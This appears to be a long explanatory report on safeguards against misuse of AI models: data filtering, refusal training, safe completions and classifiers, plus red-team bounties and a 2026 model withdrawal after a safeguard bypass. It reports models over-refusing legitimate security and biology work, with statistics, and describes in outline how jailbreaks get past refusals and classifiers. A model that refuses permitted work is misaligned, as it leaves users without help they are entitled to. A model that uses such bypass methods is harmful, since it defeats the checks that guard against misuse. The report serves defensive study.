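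A *Deep Ignorance* researcher, writing in a personal capacity, replied that Wei's account left out most of what a reader would need to judge it. Wei had not said how careful the filter was, or whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones, as the *Deep Ignorance* team had. He also had not said whether the tests were exam questions or realistic tasks, or whether the company had run all these experiments or partly extrapolated from simpler ones. Another participant pointed out that several of Wei's statements were predictions, and asked what had changed since the fairly positive study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic.

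Possibly not much had changed. Chen and colleagues had also filtered narrowly, and their filter left two thirds of the model's measured knowledge intact. EleutherAI's much broader filter removed more. The published experiments therefore support Wei's claim that narrow filters do little and broad ones do more. The disagreement is over how much a broad filter harms the model. Wei worried that it would make the model less useful to scientists, which the general exams EleutherAI used don't measure.

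The two sides also had different targets. Another commenter recalled that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the level at which company policy requires stronger safeguards, but the model did not end up clearly below it. That level is low compared with what leading models can do, and staying under it when the model has search and other tools is much harder than scoring near chance on a multiple-choice test.

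Some replies took the argument about tools further. Even if a filter removed everything dangerous from the weights and nothing else, the model could still look the material up and reason about it. The developer would need to train the model not to do so or monitor its use, and a developer who could do those things reliably would not need the filter. This is a good argument about closed models whose other safeguards work. It fails for open-weight models, which nobody can monitor, and a second safeguard is more valuable than the argument implies when the first is imperfect.

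Some have objected that a perfect filter is impossible in principle, because a sufficiently intelligent model with a general scientific education could work out how to make a weapon without having read about it, as people once did for every existing weapon. That may be true eventually, but those people also had laboratories and years of failed experiments. Having to repeat that research is still a large obstacle for a model, at least until models can do it quickly.

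In the autumn of 2026, Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, wrote that the paper may have been too optimistic. It played down the danger of models with search tools, and he now considers this a mistake that came from thinking of models as chatbots. He noted that he can write code well without help, yet still benefits enormously from agents that run his experiments around the clock. An attacker who already has the right papers might benefit in the same way.

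O'Brien also thought that Moonshot's results looked weak and that headlines about curbed hacking ability hid this. In his view, open-weight developers have only just begun to try filtering, the simplest method, and it will not keep working as models improve. Developers would need a way to stop a published model from relearning the dangerous material or reasoning about it when someone supplies it. He expects this to take new science rather than larger versions of existing methods.

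## Refusal training

Unlike the removal of training data, refusal training teaches a model to decline requests, but it leaves the dangerous ability in the weights.

### From a written policy to a refusal

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train a model to refuse requests. They write a detailed policy on what the model may help with, use it to produce example requests and answers, and train the model on them. Any vagueness in the policy is therefore likely to show up in the model's behaviour.

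*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's refusal training for o1 and o3, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI attached the relevant policy to each request, told a model to consult it, and recorded the reasoning and the answer. A second model checked the answers against the policy and discarded unsafe ones. OpenAI then fine-tuned on the original requests, without the policy, paired with the recorded reasoning and answers, so that the model learned to apply rules that were no longer in its prompt.

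Reinforcement learning came next, with rewards that depended on whether the model refused correctly. Developers often get such rewards from preference data. People or AI systems choose the better of two answers, and a separate reward model learns from these choices to score new answers.

### Why the knowledge remains

Refusal training scores only what the model writes. A model that can no longer write an exploit and one that still can but refuses would earn the same reward. Learning to refuse probably takes a much smaller change to the weights than losing the ability, so training creates little pressure to erase it. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model is an extreme case. It was trained to behave as if it knew no Korean, but relearned the language quickly afterwards.

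Yuan and colleagues describe two prompts that asked o3 for the same information, the electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. When the prompt was worded like an engineering exercise, o3 answered in full. When it began with "Tell me how to", o3 replied with a one-line apology, although the knowledge was evidently available both times.

People who have a model's weights can undo its refusals with a modest amount of fine-tuning, whereas the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* was still fairly effective after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens.

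### Judging intent from one request

The o3 example also shows how much a refusal can depend on wording. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files that might contain passwords, copy those files and delete the access logs. The requests differed only in their introductions, but all three models refused one and carried out the other, so an attacker can avoid a refusal by choosing the introduction that works.

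Often the wording of a request gives no clue to the user's intent. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how a persistence mechanism works, the part of a malicious program that keeps it running after a restart. Both defenders removing the program and attackers building one need to know this. Asking users to state their purpose doesn't help much, because the model can't check the answer. An attacker can also split a job into small requests that all look harmless.

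Linder and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring the stated purpose and judging the technical content. They ask five things about a request:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer shows
- how much it would help a defender
- how often legitimate users ask for it

Scanning a codebase for common flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing exploits for those flaws contributes much more, and finding targets and running the exploits against them completes most of the attack.

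The framework would make refusals more consistent, and developers could argue openly about where to draw the line. But it gives the hospital engineer and the criminal the same answer when they ask for the same exploit. The ratings are also partly subjective, and Linder and colleagues' experts sometimes disagreed about them. Because the framework considers each request separately, it can also miss an attack split across several requests.

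### Safe completions

A model that can't tell who is asking can still limit what it reveals. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in August 2025 under the name safe completions. Its earlier policy on illicit behaviour required the model to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would make harm materially easier. For example, the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states a harmful aim, the model should refuse to give even general information.

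The fine-tuning examples now show three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something safer. In reinforcement learning, two reward models each score the answer from 0 to 1, and the reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

A response can be helpful by doing the task or by offering a good alternative. With invented scores for helpfulness and policy compliance, a complete answer that seriously violates the policy gets 1 × 0 = 0, and a bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A careful general answer might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training favours it over both.

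Multiplying the scores can still favor a borderline answer, however. One with a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 would get 0.63, slightly more than the careful answer. Whether this happens in practice depends on how low the safety model scores borderline answers.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, and on malicious prompts they scored more than a point higher on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3.

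Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 per cent of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of pairs and less helpful in 30 per cent.

On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two matched models were equally safe, but the one with safe completions was about half a point more helpful. Of the unsafe answers GPT-5 gave, 14.7 per cent could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many ways besides safe completions, so the matched pair is better evidence of the method's effect.

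### How well partial answers hold up

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) independently tested the idea on 20 models in *OpenSafeIntent*. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and reworded the ambiguous version four times. On average, a model answered all five ambiguous wordings safely in 53 per cent of sets and all five unsafely in 21 per cent. In 25 per cent, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording.

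General answers were less safe than OpenAI's policy would suggest. When a model stayed on the risky topic but left out the procedure, the grader judged 58 per cent of its answers unsafe, against 52 per cent for direct answers. Models may give general answers mostly to the riskier questions, so the difference doesn't show that leaving out detail makes an answer less safe. Still, an explanation of why something fails can be as useful to an attacker as a list of steps. When models turned the request into a safer task and answered that one concretely, only 19 per cent of their answers were unsafe.

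GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions, had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness. When it gave an unsafe answer, it could often classify the request correctly afterwards, from the prompt alone, as needing a limited answer or a refusal. Its unsafe answers therefore often came from failing to keep to the limit while writing. These results are approximate, because one language model wrote the prompts and another graded the answers. On ambiguous prompts, the grader's harm scores were further from the human average than a typical person's.

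Later research has mostly continued in this direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, doesn't change which requests a model refuses but tries to make the refusals more explanatory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its main measure of safety and extends it to agents, counting their actions as well as their final answers. Absolute limits remain for the most dangerous work. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version of Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to write an exploit, even as a proof of concept.

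OpenAI has also trained its models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to the system card, OpenAI built its fixed sets of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, which makes the older model look worse. About one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, before any classifier had checked it.

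### Legitimate requests that models refuse

Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent.

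The models refused 43.8 per cent of requests to harden systems against attack, 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malware, 22.7 per cent of requests to assess vulnerabilities and no requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5 per cent of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of other prompts. The wording was probably not the only cause of this difference, since people use those words more often when the task is closer to an attack.

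Models refused students who said they were authorised 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent for everyone else. Removing these statements from the same tasks lowered the rate to 13.7 per cent, so most of the gap seems to come from the statements. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks. They also report a 50 per cent refusal rate for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, but their other figures imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

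Newer models still have this problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

Biologists have similar trouble, but how much depends heavily on which model they use. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts. Each group of three prompts requested the same kind of work on, respectively, a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Refusal rates ranged from under 1 per cent to about 95 per cent, with the highest from Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model.

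A model can have a high refusal rate without distinguishing dangerous proteins from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues also subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless proteins from its rate on the most dangerous group. A model that refuses everything scores zero on this measure. Grok 4.20 did best, with a difference of 79 percentage points, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. The measure still counts refusals in the dangerous group as successes, even though those prompts described legitimate research and a scientist working on an antitoxin would consider such a refusal a false positive.

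Not all of these refusals come from refusal training. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models in *RefusalBench* had the same recorded reason, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of filtering outside the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports filtering and model refusals separately for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of prompts for measuring needless refusals. A classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of the prompts, and the model itself refused another 6.2 per cent. Better refusal training could therefore have prevented only about a quarter of these blocks and refusals.

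### Adjusting refusals after training

Despite these errors, refusal training can do several things that removal cannot. A model trained to refuse can consider the rest of the conversation, so it can help with a chemistry question and then stop when the user mentions wanting to hurt someone. It can also tell the user that it is declining and why, so a security engineer who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere.

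Refusal training can also set different limits for different users with the same weights. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from accounts the company has flagged as high-risk, and to apply stricter rules to users under 18.

Refusals are also fairly easy to revise. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber on GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted security professionals and trained it to refuse less. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its usual safeguards and 2.0 per cent without the system-level ones, so its own refusals were enough to stop nearly all of these requests.

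OpenAI had also given GPT-5.6-Cyber extra training in finding and exploiting flaws, so some of the increase may reflect new skill. But Sol already had much of the ability, since it scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench in the standard setting when the system-level safeguards were off. OpenAI could therefore start from a finished model and change which requests it refused, without repeating the pretraining. Retraining is still a slow way to respond to a jailbreak that people are already using, because it takes another training run and produces a second model to test and maintain.

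## Classifiers that block requests and answers

A developer can correct a classifier without retraining the model it protects. Classifiers also stop many attacks that get past refusal training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a sample of jailbreak prompts on several versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About 16 per cent of the prompts got harmful detail from a version with no safety training, and 14 per cent did from the version trained to refuse. Adding a classifier for requests reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding another for answers reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Many of the prompts were worded innocently, which may explain why refusal training made so little difference.

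### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic's method starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the rules permitted subjects such as high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and forbade others such as acquiring restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted subjects, a classifier would tend to block anything that sounded like chemistry.

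A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers on both kinds of subject. Other programs translate these examples, reword them and combine them with known jailbreaks, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. Sharma and colleagues also had a model invent new attacks and added ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors. They fine-tuned one language model on this material to label requests and another to label answers.

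When a new subject becomes a concern, the developer can edit the rules and generate more examples. But the classifier learns mostly from invented conversations, which may not resemble real ones. Chen and colleagues had the same problem with their data filter.

The classifier for answers has to work while the model is still writing, because users see the text as it appears. At each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service stops the answer, but the user has already seen the text up to that point. A fault in the service once let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which at first looked like a successful jailbreak.

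### The first red-team test

Sharma and colleagues were mainly worried about the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable help with nearly all of them.

Of the 405 people invited to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers, about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 per report for getting the model to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, or at least 3,000 by a more cautious estimate. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

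The prototype that held out against the red team blocked about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would make a commercial product useless. The low overhead often quoted with the red-team result comes from a later version, which increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. That version covered only chemical weapons and faced only automated attacks, of which it blocked 95 per cent. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, it wrongly blocked about 1.74 per cent of traffic. So they had not yet shown that one system could be both practical and able to survive thousands of hours of expert attack. In a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers, Anthropic recorded one universal jailbreak.

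### A cheap probe, then a second check

The first design used one classifier for requests and another for answers, so attackers looked for ways to make each request and answer seem harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Red-teamers found about half as many serious jailbreaks per attempt against it, but it used 50 per cent more compute than the pair.

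To reduce the compute, they put a cheaper check in front. The final version uses a linear probe, which calculates a score at every token from the activations the model has already produced:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

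Such a probe is hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. Penalising the probe for every low score in those paragraphs would train it to give ordinary text high scores. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word would not trigger it.

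If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two raw scores, from before the conversion by σ:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The two tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone. The system can also tolerate many false positives from the probe, because a high score leads only to another check. In December 2025, the researchers ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared about 99 in every 100 of them, so the system would have blocked 0.05 per cent of all exchanges. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for dangerous topics, whereas Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts.

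The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about CBRN weapons in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic blocked (%) | Compute (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 | 100 |
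| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

Anthropic says the final version of its classifier system uses about 1 per cent extra compute, compared with 23.7 per cent for the 2025 system.

The fall in false positives is arguably smaller than the 87 per cent Anthropic describes. That figure compares the new design's rate of 0.05 per cent with 0.38 per cent for an older build of the previous design. Cunningham and colleagues also measured a newer build of the previous design, which blocked 0.073 per cent of traffic, and the new design's rate is only about a third lower than that.

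The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, red-teamers found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal one. If this version were no more robust than the first design, 198,000 attempts should have produced between three and four high-risk jailbreaks, but there would still be about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one or none. Bounties also can't rule out that a more skilled attacker would succeed. No participant found a way to get fully detailed answers to every question from the third design, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it using automated tools and a lot of effort.

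Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods on a set of difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and to 32 per cent with the other. The difference between the two suggests that a patient attacker could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

### Why most flags can be false

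Even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags if nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are malicious, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So only 99 of the roughly 599 flagged requests, or about one in six, are malicious.

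In general, if m is the malicious share of requests, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f its false-positive rate, then

malicious share of flagged requests = (m × c) ÷ (m × c + (1 − m) × f)

Even if the classifier caught every malicious request, still only about one flag in six would be correct. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.05 per cent would raise that share to about two in three. At the original false-positive rate, if 0.01 per cent of requests were malicious instead of 0.1 per cent, only about one flag in fifty would be correct.

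This limits what a developer can reasonably do with a flag. In the first example, closing the account behind every flagged request would punish about five innocent people for each guilty one. Passing the request to a weaker model does much less harm when the classifier is wrong.

Waiting for a second flag from the same account doesn't reliably identify malicious users, because false positives from one account aren't independent. A hospital's security engineer, for example, asks about attacks all day and will trigger the classifier repeatedly for the same innocent reason. If false positives were independent, two flagged requests in a row would come from a malicious user about 39 times out of 40.

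The true share of malicious requests is unknown, but the block rate on real traffic gives a hint. Anthropic's system blocks 0.05 per cent of all requests, so if 0.1 per cent were malicious, as in the example, it would miss at least half of them. Unless the system is that poor, requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are rarer than that, and many of the blocks are probably mistakes.

Anthropic built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the country's nuclear stockpile. After testing Claude for a year, the agency's staff gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company was allowed to see. Because the agency could not share secrets and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous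 prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly.

Those three figures are consistent only if about 73 per cent of the test prompts were dangerous, whereas hardly any real conversations are. The test also included few harmless prompts. If there were 300 prompts in all, about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4 per cent of harmless prompts could still flag none of those 80.

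Anthropic then used the classifier to monitor part of Claude's traffic, where it did flag harmless conversations. Many people were discussing nuclear weapons because of events in the Middle East. A second program that summarised groups of flagged conversations correctly identified these as news discussions. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

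### What the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 block

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, because it considered the model too dangerous to release without them. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights but lacks some of the blocks, and only approved organisations can use it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable's classifiers cover four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, and work on building leading AI models. At first, the safeguard for the last area could alter requests without the user's knowledge. After complaints, Anthropic changed it within two days so that it visibly fell back to Opus 4.8, as the others did.

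Like the system for CBRN weapons, the cybersecurity system runs a probe on all traffic and a language-model classifier on whatever the probe flags. Anthropic trained it mostly on long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these could do the most large-scale damage. Anthropic later published the rules, which sort requests into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
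| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing; exploit development; finding flaws that other public models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding; installing patches; analysing logs or existing malware | Allow, with some false positives |

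Under these rules, Fable can help the hospital engineer install a patch, but not write an exploit to test it. Anthropic accepts that security professionals do this high-risk work every day, but it blocks it for everyone until it has better ways to check who is asking.

The rule on finding flaws is hard to apply because it depends on whether other models could find the same flaw, and nobody can know that before someone has found it. The limit also changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Partly for this reason, the classifiers need what Anthropic calls a safety margin, which means they block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

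At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. The Hacker News notes that this figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower. But the figure is an average that includes people who use Fable for essays and spreadsheets. A security professional or a biologist would trigger the classifiers far more often, especially since Anthropic chose to divert most biology and chemistry requests at launch.

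### How well the blocks held in tests

Without safeguards, the shared model reproduced 83.8 per cent of the known software flaws in CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks. Anthropic also ran cyber tests on Fable with the fallback turned off, so that a blocked request ended there, and found that the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress. Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in these tests, so the result shows how much the classifiers cover but gives little evidence of how well they would resist an attacker.

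With the fallback on, blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. When tested without safeguards, Opus reproduced 78.1 per cent of the same flaws, about six percentage points less than Fable. Blocking Fable therefore does little to hinder an attacker who can get Opus to answer this kind of request. Fable's classifiers matter most when the task is to turn a flaw into a working exploit, because the difference between the models is much larger there.

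Anthropic reports that the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, the benchmark of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The flag came after 27 turns on average, out of a maximum of 300. A classifier that monitors a long task may need to see a lot of work before the purpose becomes clear, and by then the model has already done that work.

Deliberate attacks were more successful, though not completely. An outside bug bounty ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. The UK's AISI needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes take Fable through several steps of an attack but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI called these results interim and was still working on the method when Fable was released.

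Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but doesn't claim they are unbreakable. It wants any remaining jailbreak to be slow and expensive enough that it can notice the attempt before someone uses the jailbreak widely. This is why it began keeping all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who would prefer that it kept none. An attack spread over hundreds of innocent-looking requests may only be noticeable when somebody reviews them together.

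### The withdrawal of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable's release, the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the controls applied even to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

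The cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, the report led to concern in the White House about China's access to the model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the order gave no details of the danger. The company argued that the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. It said no leading developer could release a new model if governments recalled models over bypasses like this one.

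Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account at the end of the month. Fable had identified software flaws for the Amazon researchers and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5.

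If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Still, Anthropic was a little generous to itself in calling the behaviour routine defensive work. Under the rules it published a few days later, Fable's classifiers should block the automatic generation of exploits, and they failed to do so here, even if this exploit was too simple to matter.

The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The US testing centre CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. The government let a group of US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after an absence of almost three weeks. A lasting drawback was that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and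 debugging.

The episode illustrates the main weakness of blocking, which leaves the dangerous ability in the model. Fable's weights contained everything Mythos could do, so a hole in the classifiers might have exposed a little of that ability or nearly all of it. Anthropic, Amazon and the government took about two weeks to find out how much was exposed. In the meantime, approved defenders also lost access to Mythos 5, although the bypass had nothing to do with them. If Anthropic had removed the ability from Fable's weights, a bypass of the classifiers could have exposed much less.

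The same episode is also the best argument for blocking. Anthropic could withdraw the model within hours, repair the safeguard without retraining the model, and restore access. Moonshot could do none of this with the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that people had already downloaded. However, the repair depended on Amazon reporting what it had found. A criminal who discovers a bypass will keep quiet, and Anthropic then has to find it in its own traffic records.

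### Deciding how serious a jailbreak is

The lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was caused part of the trouble in June. That month, a well-known hacker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have broken Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the examples did not show a jailbreak of its safety systems.

Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four things:

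- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the method

If the first score is zero, the rating is zero whatever the others are. The Amazon bypass would presumably have received that rating, since other models could do the same things. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover it in 2021, before anyone knew of it, would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

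Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense, because a safeguard that only protects widely available knowledge isn't protecting much. The comparison also means ratings will fall as open models improve, even if attacks become more common. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores, so the scale would be more convincing if somebody else applied it.

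### Looser rules for Claude Opus 5

A developer can also relax a block, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), its classifiers follow those of Fable 5 with one important exception. They allow any user to have the model look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. They still block requests to look for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that people run.

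The reasoning is that the owner of a program usually has its source code, whereas an attacker often has only the binary. This offers a way to guess who is asking without checking anyone's identity, but it works best for private software. Much of the internet runs on open-source programs, whose code an attacker can download as easily as a defender can, so having the source code of those programs doesn't show which one the user is. Anthropic could take the risk partly because Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into exploits.

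Anthropic found that Opus 5 blocked far fewer defensive coding requests than Fable did, while its classifiers caught nearly the same share of harmful requests. A language model labelled which requests were defensive, so the size of the improvement depends on those labels.

The looser rules did not make the classifiers noticeably easier to break. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking them and completed one of Anthropic's sample tasks, using a method that Anthropic did not expect to work on others. Another firm, 10a Labs, completed none in about 16 hours, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan failed at every task after 150 attempts each. These tests were short compared with the 1,736 hours spent on the system for CBRN weapons, and criminals can keep trying for months.

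Anthropic has continued to put stronger models behind its classifiers. In its tests, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. Fable 5.2 followed in November, so an attacker who gets past the classifiers now has more to gain than in June.

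## What a reduced public model loses against a restricted stronger one

Anthropic has tried both removal and blocking, so its products allow a rough comparison of the two. During 2026 it released Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, which are public models with less training in hacking. Claude Fable 5 is a stronger model restricted by classifiers, and Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with fewer restrictions, available only to approved users.

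### From Mythos Preview to Opus 5

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to sell to the public. The model could find and exploit zero-day flaws, which a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for offering the model only to partners that maintain important software, although the company's safety policy did not require the restriction. hugobowne's *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's security tests, adds that the model could also find such flaws in closed-source programs, and that nearly all existing security benchmarks had become too easy for it.

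Anthropic's public models were far behind its restricted Mythos Preview at writing exploits. R&D World reports that, with safeguards off, Mythos Preview wrote a full working exploit in 70.8 per cent of attempts on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8, which came out in May.

Later in April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone. techyes' *Anthropic claude opus 4 7 cybersecurity* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's security skills fell short of Mythos Preview's, and that during training the company had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to reduce them more than others. The quoted statement includes no method or measured effect, so the experiments may explain much of the gap in security skills between the two models or hardly any of it.

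Anthropic described a simpler approach for its next models in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, saying that it intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. It also didn't optimise Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, for security work. Anthropic gave Sonnet 5 lighter safeguards than Mythos-class models because it was much less capable of carrying out cyberattacks.

Reducing a skill requires working against it, for example through unlearning, which can damage related abilities or merely hide the skill. A developer who instead never teaches the skill, by leaving out exercises in breaking into computer systems, avoids that damage and leaves no hidden knowledge from those exercises for an attacker to recover. But the model can still pick up the skill from other training, so the skill can grow whenever the model gets better at programming.

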